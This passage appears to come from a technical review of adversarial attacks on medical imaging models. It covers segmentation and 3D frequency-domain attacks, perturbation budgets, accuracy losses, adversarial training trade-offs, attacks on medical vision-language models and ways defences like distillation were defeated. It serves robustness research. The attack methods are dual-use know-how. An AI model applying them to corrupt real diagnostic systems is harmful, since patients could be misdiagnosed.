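| All pixels in the sum | 47% | 4.60 | 43% | 11.76 |
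| Only unmatched pixels | 94% | 2.82 | 89% | 4.11 |
| Unmatched pixels and changing multiplier | 97% | 2.47 | 89% | 3.88 |

Most of the improvement came from dropping the matched pixels. With the first version, optic disc predictions agreed with the target on 94% of pixels but had an IoU of only 47%, so pixel agreement is a poor measure of success.

The update contains no distance penalty and no projection, so it doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. Ozbulak and colleagues describe the changes as mostly invisible, but the largest change to a single value averaged 0.16 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than 40 grey levels, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 would exclude these images.

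Other attacks change the constraint altogether. *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning* (2019) describes an attack that deforms the anatomy as well as the appearance and lowers the Dice score by a chosen amount. But moving an organ's edge also moves the correct outline, so these images fit the definition of an adversarial image less well.

### Three-dimensional scans

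CT and MRI scans are stacks of slices, and segmentation models for them classify small cubes called voxels. Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021) adapted AutoAttack to these models in *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*. PGD can also be used, usually to lower a differentiable version of the Dice score, but it still limits the change to each voxel separately.

In *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation*, Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2023) perturb frequencies instead of voxels.

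1. Split the scan into cubes and apply a three-dimensional cosine transform to each, which rewrites the cube as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine.
2. Divide each wave's coefficient by an entry in a table q, round the result and multiply it by the same entry.
3. Transform back, run the model and compute the segmentation loss minus a penalty for visible changes in structure.
4. Raise or lower each entry in q by 1 according to the sign of its gradient, and keep it between 1 and a cap, q_max.

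With an entry of 20, a coefficient of 47 becomes 40 and a coefficient of 8 becomes 0. JPEG compression discards detail in much the same way, but here the attack determines which detail is lost. The cap on the entries, q_max, replaces ε as the constraint. With q_max at 30, no coefficient changes by more than 15, but changing a single coefficient affects every voxel in its cube.

Because the two constraints have different units, Hanif and colleagues compared the attacks using LPIPS, a similarity score computed from the features of a network trained on photographs. On the segmentation model UNETR, PGD with a budget of 8/255 lowered the Dice score from 74.3 to 50.8 (out of 100), with a similarity of 95.3. The frequency attack lowered it further, to 29.8, with less measured distortion (a similarity of 96.9).

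*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (Malik, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) tests both attacks on six architectures and four scan datasets. The table shows the average drop in Dice score, in points. The transfer columns average over all 30 pairs of different models.

| Scans | PGD, white-box | Frequency, white-box | PGD, transfer | Frequency, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
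| Abdominal CT (30 scans) | 41.3 | 56.2 | 3.0 | 40.8 |
| Abdominal CT (1,112 scans) | 47.9 | 58.7 | 5.0 | 45.7 |
| Heart MRI | 61.5 | 33.0 | 3.9 | 25.7 |
| Head and neck CT/PET | 38.9 | 26.7 | 11.6 | 8.4 |

The frequency attack transferred far better than PGD on three of the four collections, but not on the head and neck scans, where the task is to outline tumours. Its effect came mainly from its low-frequency components. In the supplement, Malik and colleagues suggest that frequency changes affect general patterns that different models share. A simpler explanation is that heavy compression removes information every model needs. Their random-noise control, which lowered the Dice score by only one or two points on average, does not test this explanation. A control that compressed the scans equally strongly without using gradients would test it.

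Transfer can also depend heavily on the cap, q_max. For one pair of models on the smaller abdominal collection, lowering q_max from 30 to 20 reduced the fall in the Dice score from 46 points to 11.

Which attack appears stronger can also depend on the measure. Malik and colleagues also report the 95% Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart the true and predicted boundaries are after ignoring the worst 5% of points. On the smaller abdominal collection, the frequency attack lowered the Dice score more, but PGD increased this distance by about 15% more.

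In the white-box results, the convolutional SegResNet lost the most, 47.0 Dice points on average. The two models built on Mamba, a recent alternative to the transformer, lost 43.8 and 42.4 points, although Mamba-based models are the most vulnerable according to the abstract. The transformer-based UNETR lost the least, at 34.2 points. Its Dice scores on unaltered scans were lower to begin with, but it also lost a smaller share of its original score than SegResNet, about 47% compared with about 58%.

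### The Stabilised Medical Image Attack

Qi, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Stabilized Medical Image Attacks*, wanted one attack that would work on CT slices, retinal photographs and endoscopy images. They found that ordinary gradient attacks worked unevenly across these types and that the perturbation kept changing direction from one step to the next. They blamed noise in the images, which they thought created local maxima where an attack could get stuck. Their attack maximises

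L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · L(f(x + δ), f(x + W∗δ))

where f is the model's output, λ is a weight and W∗δ is the perturbation after a Gaussian blur. The first part, the loss-deviation term, is the usual attack loss. The second, the loss-stabilisation term, penalises a perturbation whose effect changes when it is blurred. The idea is to keep the search in flat regions of the loss, where a small change in δ makes little difference.

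Qi and colleagues also argue, using an approximation, that the second term pulls the class probabilities towards equality, so every step has the same target. This argument seems incomplete, because the term is also zero for any perturbation that blurring leaves unchanged, whatever the probabilities are. The term's bias towards smooth perturbations may explain more of the effect.

| Task and measure | Unaltered | Deviation term only | Both terms |
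|---|---|---|---|
| Lung segmentation on CT, accuracy | 87.8% | 69.2% | 60.8% |
| Artefact detection in endoscopy, mean average precision | 43.4% | 17.3% | 3.5% |
| Grading of diabetic eye disease, accuracy | 81.8% | 69.4% | 57.4% |

The second term helped on all three tasks, but the perturbation budgets make it hard to tell how much a specifically medical attack is needed. Qi and colleagues set ε to 0.05 for the CT slices, 0.01 for endoscopy and 0.00005 for retinal photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the last figure is about an eightieth of a grey level, and ten steps of that size add up to an eighth. Saving the photograph as an 8-bit file would round the perturbation away. PGD left the grading model 67.5% accurate at this budget, but at ordinary budgets PGD alone defeats undefended retinal classifiers.

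### What a budget means for a medical image

CT scanners commonly store 12 bits per voxel, or 4,096 levels, which allows changes 16 times finer than in an 8-bit image. Software usually applies a window, which stretches part of this range to fill the scale from 0 to 1 and clips the rest. If the window covers 400 levels, a budget of 1/255 after windowing is about 1.6 stored levels, whereas 1/255 of the full range is about 16. Voxels well outside the window have a gradient of zero because clipping removes any small change to them.

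Networks designed for photographs expect three colour channels, so developers often copy a greyscale X-ray into all three. An attack that changes the copies independently produces a coloured image that a greyscale file can't store. To avoid this, the attack has to add up the three gradients for each pixel and apply the same change to all three copies.

Resizing and normalisation also affect the constraint. Xu and colleagues shrank chest X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, then normalised them using the mean and standard deviation of a large photograph collection. A perturbation computed on the small image still has to be converted into a change to the original file. If the software shrinks an image by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, raising all 16 pixels by one level raises the small pixel by one level, but raising half and lowering half by one level leaves it unchanged. An attacker can include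 the resizing in the chain rule only if they know which method the software uses. Normalisation changes the units of ε. With the usual standard deviations of about 0.225, an ε of 0.02 after normalisation is about 1.1/255 of the original range.

Even at equal budgets, a perturbation may be visible in one type of image and not in another. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova and colleagues found that a budget of 2.55/255 was subtle but visible in chest X-rays and almost imperceptible in retinal and tissue images. Structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small neighbourhoods, also varied between image types at the same budget, and was lower for FGSM images than for PGD images in all three types.

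Bortsova and colleagues suggest differences in colour, homogeneity, contrast and resolution as possible causes. The SSIM formula shows why homogeneity could matter. If a perturbation leaves the local average brightness unchanged and is unrelated to the local pattern, SSIM is

(2σ² + c) / (2σ² + s² + c)

where σ is the standard deviation of the original pixels, s is that of the perturbation, and c is a constant, usually 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1. Take s = 0.01, which is the same 2.55/255. In a perfectly flat area, SSIM is 0.90. In a textured area with σ = 0.1, it is 0.995. The same change stands out against a smooth background and disappears into stained tissue.

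No accepted SSIM value separates visible from invisible changes, so Bortsova and colleagues recommend a blinded study with medical experts instead. Informal judgements of visibility vary widely. In *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022) saw no difference in brain MRI at ε = 0.01, small changes at 0.07 and obvious noise only at 0.15. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.07 is about 18 grey levels, seven times the budget that was visible in X-rays.

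Some attacks therefore add constraints that depend on the image's content. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), for example, limits changes to lesion areas and penalises altered texture. Visibility also depends on the display settings. If a radiologist narrows the display window to a tenth of the range, every change in brightness within it becomes ten times larger on the screen.

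## How far accuracy falls when the model's gradients are known

An attack that uses the diagnostic model's gradients can usually defeat it by changing each pixel by at most a few grey levels, unless the model was specially trained to resist such attacks. Ma and colleagues made the most detailed early measurements in 2019, when they extended the experiments by Finlayson and colleagues to four attacks and a range of limits on the pixel changes.

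### Four attacks on three diagnostic tasks

Ma and colleagues kept the same public image collections, ResNet-50 design and three tasks: diabetic retinopathy, collapsed lung and melanoma. All attacks were untargeted, with budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255. The table gives accuracies for a budget of 1/255. "CW" here means PGD on the margin loss.

| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
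| None | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| FGSM | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| Basic iterative method, 40 steps | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| CW, 20 steps | 0.04% | 0% | 0.2% |

The networks took pixel values from −1 to 1. If ε refers to that scale, the perturbations were at most half a grey level.

The skin accuracies under attack appear to count only the 467 of 533 test images that the model had classified correctly before the attack. They match whole numbers of images out of 467 (140 for FGSM, two for PGD and one for each of the other attacks) but not out of 533.

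The X-ray model's published AUC on unaltered images was only 61.25%, despite its 94.0% accuracy. A true AUC that low would mean the model could hardly rank collapsed lungs above healthy ones, but the figure is probably not a true AUC. The evidence comes from the skin model, for which every published AUC equals, to two decimal places, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on benign moles, if the 467 correctly classified images comprised 82 melanomas and 385 benign moles. Such an average depends on a single cut-off and doesn't measure how well the model ranks patients.

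If the X-ray figure is the same kind of average, the accuracies on healthy and diseased images add up to 122.5%. Assuming most of the test images were healthy, accuracy on healthy images was at least 94%, so the model found between 22.5% and 28.5% of the collapsed lungs. Its fall to 0% under PGD would then come mostly from false alarms on healthy X-rays, because it already missed most collapsed lungs before the attack.

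By the same calculation, FGSM left 135 of the 385 benign moles in the skin images correctly classified but only five of the 82 melanomas, so making the classifier miss a melanoma was much easier than making it report a false one.

Ma and colleagues also trained X-ray models with a third class, "mass", and a fourth, "nodule". Every iterative attack reduced the accuracy of all the X-ray models to 0% at a budget of 1/255, so the table shows results at 0.3/255.

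| Attack | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 90.0% | 84.3% |
| FGSM | 16.3% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Basic iterative method | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| CW | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

They conclude that models with more classes are more vulnerable. The FGSM results clearly support this, but the iterative attacks left so little accuracy that the differences between models are tiny, and CW was least effective with three classes. More classes also mean more wrong labels that count as success for an untargeted attack. A nodule is essentially a small mass, so switching between those two labels may take only a very small perturbation.

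### Are medical models easier to attack?

Ma and colleagues' best-known claim is that medical models are much easier to attack than models for everyday photographs. They compare their perturbation budgets of under 1/255 with the budgets of over 8/255 that attacks on photographs often need, citing Kurakin and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

This comparison is unfair because the ImageNet figure is for targeted attacks, which have to make the classifier output one particular class out of 1,000. Untargeted attacks on photographs also succeed at small budgets. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, halved a classifier's accuracy with a single FGSM step of 2/255. If extra classes make an untargeted attack easier, as Ma and colleagues argue, photographs with 1,000 classes should be easier to attack than X-rays with two, other things being equal.

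*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still repeats the claim, citing accuracies of 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI at a budget of 0.004, or about 1/255. These figures come from an experiment with VGG16, an older convolutional network, on 2,600 lung nodules, 1,696 breast lesions and 4,000 brain lesions. In each case, the task was to decide whether cancer was present.

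Before the attack, the models misclassified 24.6% of the CT images, 23.6% of the mammograms and 6.4% of the MRI images, and their accuracies after the attack were almost the same percentages. With two classes, this happens when an attack pushes each image away from the model's original prediction instead of the true diagnosis, because reversing a wrong prediction makes it correct. If that is the explanation, PGD changed nearly every prediction in all three tasks, and the CT model kept a higher accuracy than the MRI model because it had made more mistakes before the attack, not because it was more robust.

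The cancer experiment compared medical images with other images better than Ma and colleagues had. Under the same attack settings, models with the same architecture kept 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs and 99.0% on MNIST digits. However, those images are only 32 and 28 pixels wide, respectively, each collection has at least 60,000 images, and both tasks have ten classes. The CT and mammography models were also less accurate before the attack, at about 75% and 76%, than the CIFAR-10 model, at 86%.

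Low ordinary accuracy matters because a model's mistakes tend to lie close to its decision boundary. When the experimenters removed the 20% of test images that needed the smallest perturbations, accuracy on the remaining unaltered images rose by 5.9 points for CT, 3.7 for mammography and 5.2 for MRI. A weak model probably has many images near its boundary, whatever they show. A fair test would match image size, number of classes, amount of training data and ordinary accuracy, and neither comparison did.

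Some diagnostic models retain some accuracy at a perturbation of 1/255. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a benchmark with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Budget | Retina, two classes | Retina, four classes | Skin, two classes | Skin, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
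| No attack | 71.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% | 60.0% |
| 1/255 | 12.8% | 6.7% | 36.9% | 8.5% |
| 2/255 | 3.8% | 2.5% | 22.1% | 2.4% |
| 4/255 | 0% | 0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

These models were poor even without an attack, partly because the retinal ones were trained on only 960 photographs. The two-class skin model still kept more than half its accuracy at a perturbation size of 1/255, while Ma and colleagues' much more accurate skin model kept almost none. Medical models evidently differ so much that any general statement about "medical images" is doubtful.

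The measured accuracy in the benchmark also depends on the attack. On the two-class retinal task at 1/255, accuracy was 21.3% under PGD and 12.8% under AutoAttack. Dong and colleagues used a PGD step of 1/255, which was the whole budget, so PGD could not make fine adjustments. On the two-class skin task, accuracy under PGD rose slightly from 12.5% at 4/255 to 12.8% at 8/255. True robustness can't rise with the budget, because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. PGD must have missed adversarial images that AutoAttack found. AutoAttack's better search took longer, at 739 seconds on the retinal images compared with 23 for PGD.

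### Textured images and oversized networks

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for why medical models are vulnerable. The first is that medical images contain a lot of biological texture. They used the input gradient to draw saliency maps, which show where small changes affect the loss most, and found that the sensitive areas were much larger in some medical images than in photographs. An attack can therefore use many pixels that are unrelated to the diagnosis. But the evidence is a handful of example images, and Ma and colleagues call this explanation partial because some photographs also have complex textures.

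Ma and colleagues put more weight on the second explanation, that networks designed for 1,000 classes of photographs are too large for simple medical tasks. In an intermediate layer of ResNet-50, the features for medical images looked much simpler than those for photographs. They also changed images by up to 8/255 along two directions, one from the attacked model's gradient and one from surrogate models, and plotted the loss. The loss rose very steeply around the medical images but stayed fairly flat around the photographs.

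The plots can't show that network size is the cause, because the experiment did not vary it. The steepness of the loss is also an imperfect measure of vulnerability, because rescaling a model's logits changes the steepness without changing the predicted classes.

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, tested the second explanation by varying the network. They used ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers and a plain convolutional network with five layers. They trained each network from random weights ten times, on different splits of the data. The tasks were detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, detecting melanoma on skin images, and sorting optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show cross-sections of the retina, into four classes. The table gives average accuracy under 20-step PGD, at the budgets where the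 gap between networks was widest. All the networks were 95% to 97% accurate on unaltered images.

| Task and budget | Five-layer network | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, 1/255 | 88.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Skin, 0.1/255 | 92.6% | 53.3% | 38.2% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| OCT, 2/255 | 78.4% | 55.9% | 35.2% | 38.0% | 36.1% |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that simpler networks are more robust, and recommend choosing the smallest one that performs adequately. The five-layer network was the most robust by a wide margin on all three tasks, and ResNet-8 always came second. Among the deeper networks, depth made no consistent difference. ResNet-50 did slightly better than ResNet-20 on skin and OCT images, but these gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of about 15 points for ResNet-50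 on skin images).

The five-layer network also differs from the ResNets in using large filters (7 by 7 pixels) and having no shortcut connections between layers. Its convolutional layers contain about 8.5 million weights, roughly a third as many as a standard ResNet-50, but an eight-layer ResNet can have far fewer than the five-layer network. The result is therefore good evidence that this network was harder to attack with FGSM and PGD, but weaker evidence that having too many weights makes a model fragile.

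The OCT results are also hard to compare with the other two rows because Rodriguez and colleagues aimed every attack at the class the model considered least likely. With four classes, this is usually the hardest wrong class to reach, so an untargeted attack might have lowered OCT accuracy much further.

More recent work gives little reason to rely on architecture alone for protection. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) compares four compact models on small medical data sets. Accuracy fell sharply for all four under both FGSM and PGD. ZACH-ViT, a transformer, had the best average rank under FGSM, but ABMIL had the best under PGD. The best-performing model under FGSM also varied between data sets.

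### What adversarial training recovers and what it costs

Adversarial training helps much more than changing the architecture, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Dong and colleagues trained models on PGD images with a budget of 8/255. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Perturbation-Adaptive Adversarial Training on Medical Image Classification*, used an L2 budget of 0.3 and averaged the results over six convolutional networks. The table shows accuracy after ordinary training, then after adversarial training. The attack is AutoAttack at 8/255 for Dong and colleagues, and 20-step PGD for Li and colleagues.

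| Study and network | Task | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, ResNet-18 | Retina, two classes | 71.3% → 58.8% | 0% → 42.1% |
| Dong, ResNet-18 | Skin, three classes | 60.0% → 52.0% | 0.1% → 20.9% |
| Dong, Wide-ResNet | Retina, four classes | 63.7% → 57.9% | 0% → 41.5% |
| Dong, Wide-ResNet | Skin, three classes | 69.6% → 62.4% | 0% → 31.8% |
| Li, six networks | Skin, three classes | 74.0% → 69.1% | 12.3% → 62.3% |

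The last row looks best partly because its budget is small. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 0.3 is a root-mean-square change of a fifth of a grey level. Li and colleagues also propose giving each training image its own budget, smaller for images whose loss rises a lot under attack and larger for the rest. Combining this with a term that keeps the outputs for original and perturbed images similar gave an accuracy of 70.7% on unaltered images and 64.7% under PGD. The drop in accuracy on unaltered images from adversarial training shrank from 4.8 points to 3.3.

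A small drop in accuracy under attack does not by itself make a model useful. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, a two-class retinal model trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training, was 55.0% accurate on unaltered images and 49.2% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255, when a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. A model that gave every patient the same diagnosis would lose no accuracy under attack, so accuracy under attack means little without the accuracy on unaltered images.

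The loss of accuracy can be much larger than in the table. Rodriguez and colleagues adversarially trained their four ResNets, with training budgets of 3/255 for X-rays, 1/255 for skin images and 10/255 for OCT. Each cell below gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under PGD at the budget named in the row.

| Task and test budget | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
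| Chest X-ray, 10/255 | 94.0% / 82.1% | 88.3% / 74.1% | 84.9% / 73.0% | 89.9% / 61.1% |
| Skin, 1/255 | 88.1% / 82.4% | 89.6% / 74.5% | 88.0% / 80.0% | 89.6% / 74.9% |
| OCT, 4/255 | 78.1% / 47.3% | 71.0% / 62.6% | 62.8% / 57.1% | 88.7% / 68.0% |

On X-rays, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by between 3 and 12 points. On OCT it lowered accuracy by about 6 points for ResNet-50 and 32 for ResNet-32, possibly because the training budget was so large. The exact drops for skin or OCT are uncertain because the paper lists the same starting accuracy on both tasks for each of the four ResNets, to two decimal places, and one set is probably a copying error.

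ResNet-8 was the most robust of the four on X-rays and skin, but ResNet-50 was the most robust on OCT. Dong and colleagues also found an advantage for larger networks after adversarial training. On the four-class retinal task at 8/255, the Wide-ResNet kept 41.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and the much smaller MobileNetV2 kept 24.2%. The Wide-ResNet was more accurate without an attack, but it also kept a larger share of that accuracy, 72% compared with 54%. The advice to choose the smallest adequate network therefore applies at most to models without adversarial training. Networks may need the extra capacity to learn to resist perturbations.

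Adversarial training sometimes causes no loss of performance on unaltered images. Dong and colleagues trained a multi-label model on 8,000 chest X-rays, and its AUC on unaltered images was 71.0% after ordinary training, 71.4% after adversarial training at 8/255 and 73.6% at 4/255. Under PGD at 4/255, the ordinary model's AUC was 14.0%, and the two adversarially trained models scored 53.1% and 51.7%. Dong and colleagues suggest that small perturbations act as extra training data when the images have similar anatomy and backgrounds. The small training set may also have left more room for improvement.

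Adversarial training also lowered segmentation scores on unaltered images only slightly. A U-Net, a standard segmentation network, outlined skin lesions with a Dice score of 0.883 after ordinary training and 0.867 after adversarial training. PGD at 8/255, attacking the Dice score directly, reduced these scores to 0.140 and 0.694. For lungs on X-rays, adversarial training lowered the score on unaltered images from 0.988 to 0.981 and raised the score under the same attack from 0.246 to 0.860.

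In the cancer experiment, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by up to 42.9 percentage points for CT, 35.7 for mammography and 73.2 for MRI. Robustness improved little when the perturbations used in training were too small, and the model failed to learn even the unaltered images when they were too large.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) supports the idea that ordinary models owe part of their accuracy to nonrobust features, which help a model predict the right class but which a small perturbation can reverse. Models that relied on these features fell to 0% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) under AutoAttack at 4/255 on all five medical datasets tested. Adversarially trained models kept between 57% and 74%, which was 6 to 19 points below their accuracy on unaltered images. If nonrobust features are useful, a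 model that learns to ignore them has less information, which would explain why making a model robust usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images.

The same trade-off appears in photograph classifiers. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust ImageNet models were 50% to 84% accurate on unaltered photographs, compared with a reference of 93.6%, and 26% to 64% accurate under AutoAttack at 4/255. The loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs remained substantial between models of the same architecture. Robust medical models often lose less accuracy, but their tasks have far fewer classes, so this does not show that the trade-off is milder in medicine.

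### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and produce a written answer. Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMed-R1*, tested them on OmniMedVQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about eight types of medical image. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model with about four billion weights, on roughly 71,000 image–question pairs. One version answered directly, and the other wrote out its reasoning first. The second version's training included a reinforcement learning stage that rewarded good reasoning.

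| Model | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no medical fine-tuning | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, direct answer | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with reasoning | 94.3% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, direct answer | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, with reasoning | 91.5% | 84.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model 17 points more accurate on unaltered images but 33 points less accurate under attack. Adversarial fine-tuning recovered most of that loss while lowering accuracy on unaltered images by less than 3 points. The original model's scores for each image type are all whole percentages, which suggests that Pramana and colleagues tested it on a smaller sample, perhaps 100 questions per type. But sampling error alone can't explain a gap of 33 points.

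The 25% accuracy under PGD is higher than the near-zero accuracies of the classifiers and matches what a model would score by guessing among four options. A fully successful untargeted attack would leave no correct answers. The perturbations may have removed the useful information from the image without pushing the model towards a wrong answer. If so, a stronger attack could reduce accuracy further, including that of the adversarially trained versions.

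After adversarial fine-tuning, the reasoning version did 2.2 points better under attack than the direct version. Pramana and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning improves robustness, but the reasoning version also had a second stage of adversarial training, which could account for the difference. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reasoning version did about one point worse under attack than the direct one.

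The size of the perturbations is also unclear. During training, the perturbation budget was 0.01 and applied to the model's input embeddings (the lists of numbers into which it converts its input), so it has no direct equivalent in grey levels. Pramana and colleagues also describe FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack but tested only PGD, and they acknowledge that they did not try attacks aimed at the model's reasoning.

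Dong and colleagues tested whether robustness carries over to images from new hospitals. They adversarially fine-tuned a chest X-ray version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on one collection and tested it on three others without further training. With the best of three fine-tuning methods, 20-step PGD lowered AUC from 0.702 to 0.541 on ChestX-ray14 and from 0.866 to 0.694 on CheXpert. On PadChest, which covers 192 findings, many of them rare, AUC fell from 0.627 to 0.505, which is about chance level.

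## When an attack fails although the model is not robust

An attack may fail to find an adversarial image even when one exists. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one working attack refutes a defence, so the defence's designer has to show that no attack can work. They examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Once they had worked around this, six of the seven failed completely and one failed partially.

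A model in this state has gradient masking. Adversarial images still exist within the budget, but the input gradient does not lead to them.

### How gradients become useless

One cause is extreme confidence, which can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss round to zero. Croce and Hein defeated a defence with this property by rescaling its logits. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients even in ordinary networks trained on images of ballots, because their outputs were often exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other. A two-class diagnostic model could have the same problem.

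Preprocessing can also make gradients useless to an attack. If the software rounds each pixel to the nearest of a few levels, a tiny change in the pixel usually has no effect, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere, even though a larger change can still alter the model's answer. Some defences instead clean the image with a generative model, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, notes that software can compute incorrect gradients through this step.

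Randomness is a third cause. If the model adds new noise each time it processes an image, the gradient from one run may not work on the next. Evaluators therefore average gradients over many runs.

Low-precision arithmetic is a less obvious case. Rounding the values that pass between layers makes the output a step function of the pixels, with a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Rounding only the weights does not have this effect, because it changes only the network's constants, and the output still varies smoothly or piecewise linearly with the pixels.

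### Defensive distillation

The best-known historical case is defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed as a protection against adversarial images. It works as follows.

1. Train a network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax.
2. Replace the labels of the training images with this network's probabilities, such as 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
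3. Train a second network on these labels at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network with T set to 1.

During training, only the divided logits affect the loss, so the network learns to produce logits about T times larger than usual. Step 4 removes the division but leaves the large logits. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the average sum of the logits' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482 on handwritten digits with T = 100. With logits this large, the softmax gradient practically disappears.

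Papernot's own attack, which changes a few pixels to fully black or white, succeeded on only 0.45% of images. The published version chose pixels by their effect on the logits and gave equal weight to changes in every logit, although raising a logit from −100 to −90 has almost no effect on the model's answer. Distillation magnified this flaw. Choosing pixels by their effect on the softmax probabilities would have fixed it, but the softmax gradients had vanished.

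Carlini and Wagner restored the gradients by dividing the logits by T again during the attack, and made two smaller changes. The attack then produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. The comparison is not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped. Dividing all the logits by T doesn't change which is highest, so the adversarial images must also fool the distilled network without that division. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which came out later in 2016 and uses differences between logits, also succeeded on distilled networks every time.

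### What each check rules out

Evaluators try to rule out the other explanations for a failed attack one at a time.

| Check | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| More steps and restarts | The search stopped too early or got stuck |
| Several losses | The loss went flat, or rose without changing the class |
| Attacks without gradients | The gradients were zero, random or misleading |
| Perturbations from another model | The same |
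| Larger budgets | The attack fails even where adversarial images must exist |

No single check is enough, because more steps don't help when the gradient is zero, and the margin loss avoids saturation but can't restore a gradient lost to rounding.

Gradient-free attacks change the image, observe the output and keep the changes that help. If one of them beats PGD, PGD's gradients are probably poor. If it loses, that is weaker evidence that the gradients are good. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from small random changes, and found signs of gradient masking in only one type of model. For most models, SPSA used 16 samples per estimate on images with 784 pixels. Such an estimate has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with the true gradient, so SPSA might lose to PGD even when PGD's gradients are poor.

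In the budget check, an ε of half the intensity range lets an attack turn every image into the same mid-grey, so the model must assign them all the same class. If ε is the full range, any image can become any other, so accuracy should reach 0% unless the model always predicts the same class. The attack is therefore weak if accuracy levels off well above zero as ε grows, or if accuracy rises with ε, as it did slightly when Dong and colleagues ran PGD on their two-class skin model.

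A white-box attack should do at least as well as a transfer attack. In the chest X-ray study by Ghamizi and colleagues, the model trained on combined data did worse under perturbations computed on other models than under those computed on the model itself, which suggests that the white-box attack missed some adversarial images.

Another control replaces the gradient of a suspect component with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses images to remove perturbations. The attack worked about as well as before, so the real gradient had contributed little and much of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking.

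AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, packages several of these checks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with the difference of logits ratio as its loss.
- FAB, a gradient attack that searches for the smallest perturbation.
- Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches and uses no gradients.

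An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in AutoAttack fail on it. The settings are fixed, so a defence's designers can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models. But AutoAttack's second attack needs at least four classes, so many diagnostic models, which have fewer, require a different loss.

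*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) prefers FGSM and PGD, partly because AutoAttack reduces nearly every ordinary model to below 10% accuracy. It also cites criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. These objections matter more for predicting what a real attacker would do than for testing whether adversarial images exist. The low accuracies under AutoAttack show that such images exist.

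A model that passes every check may still not be robust. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of gradient masking, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof of robustness. Some defences that add noise mask gradients without showing the signs. An evaluator therefore also needs an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence.

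### Detectors of adversarial medical images

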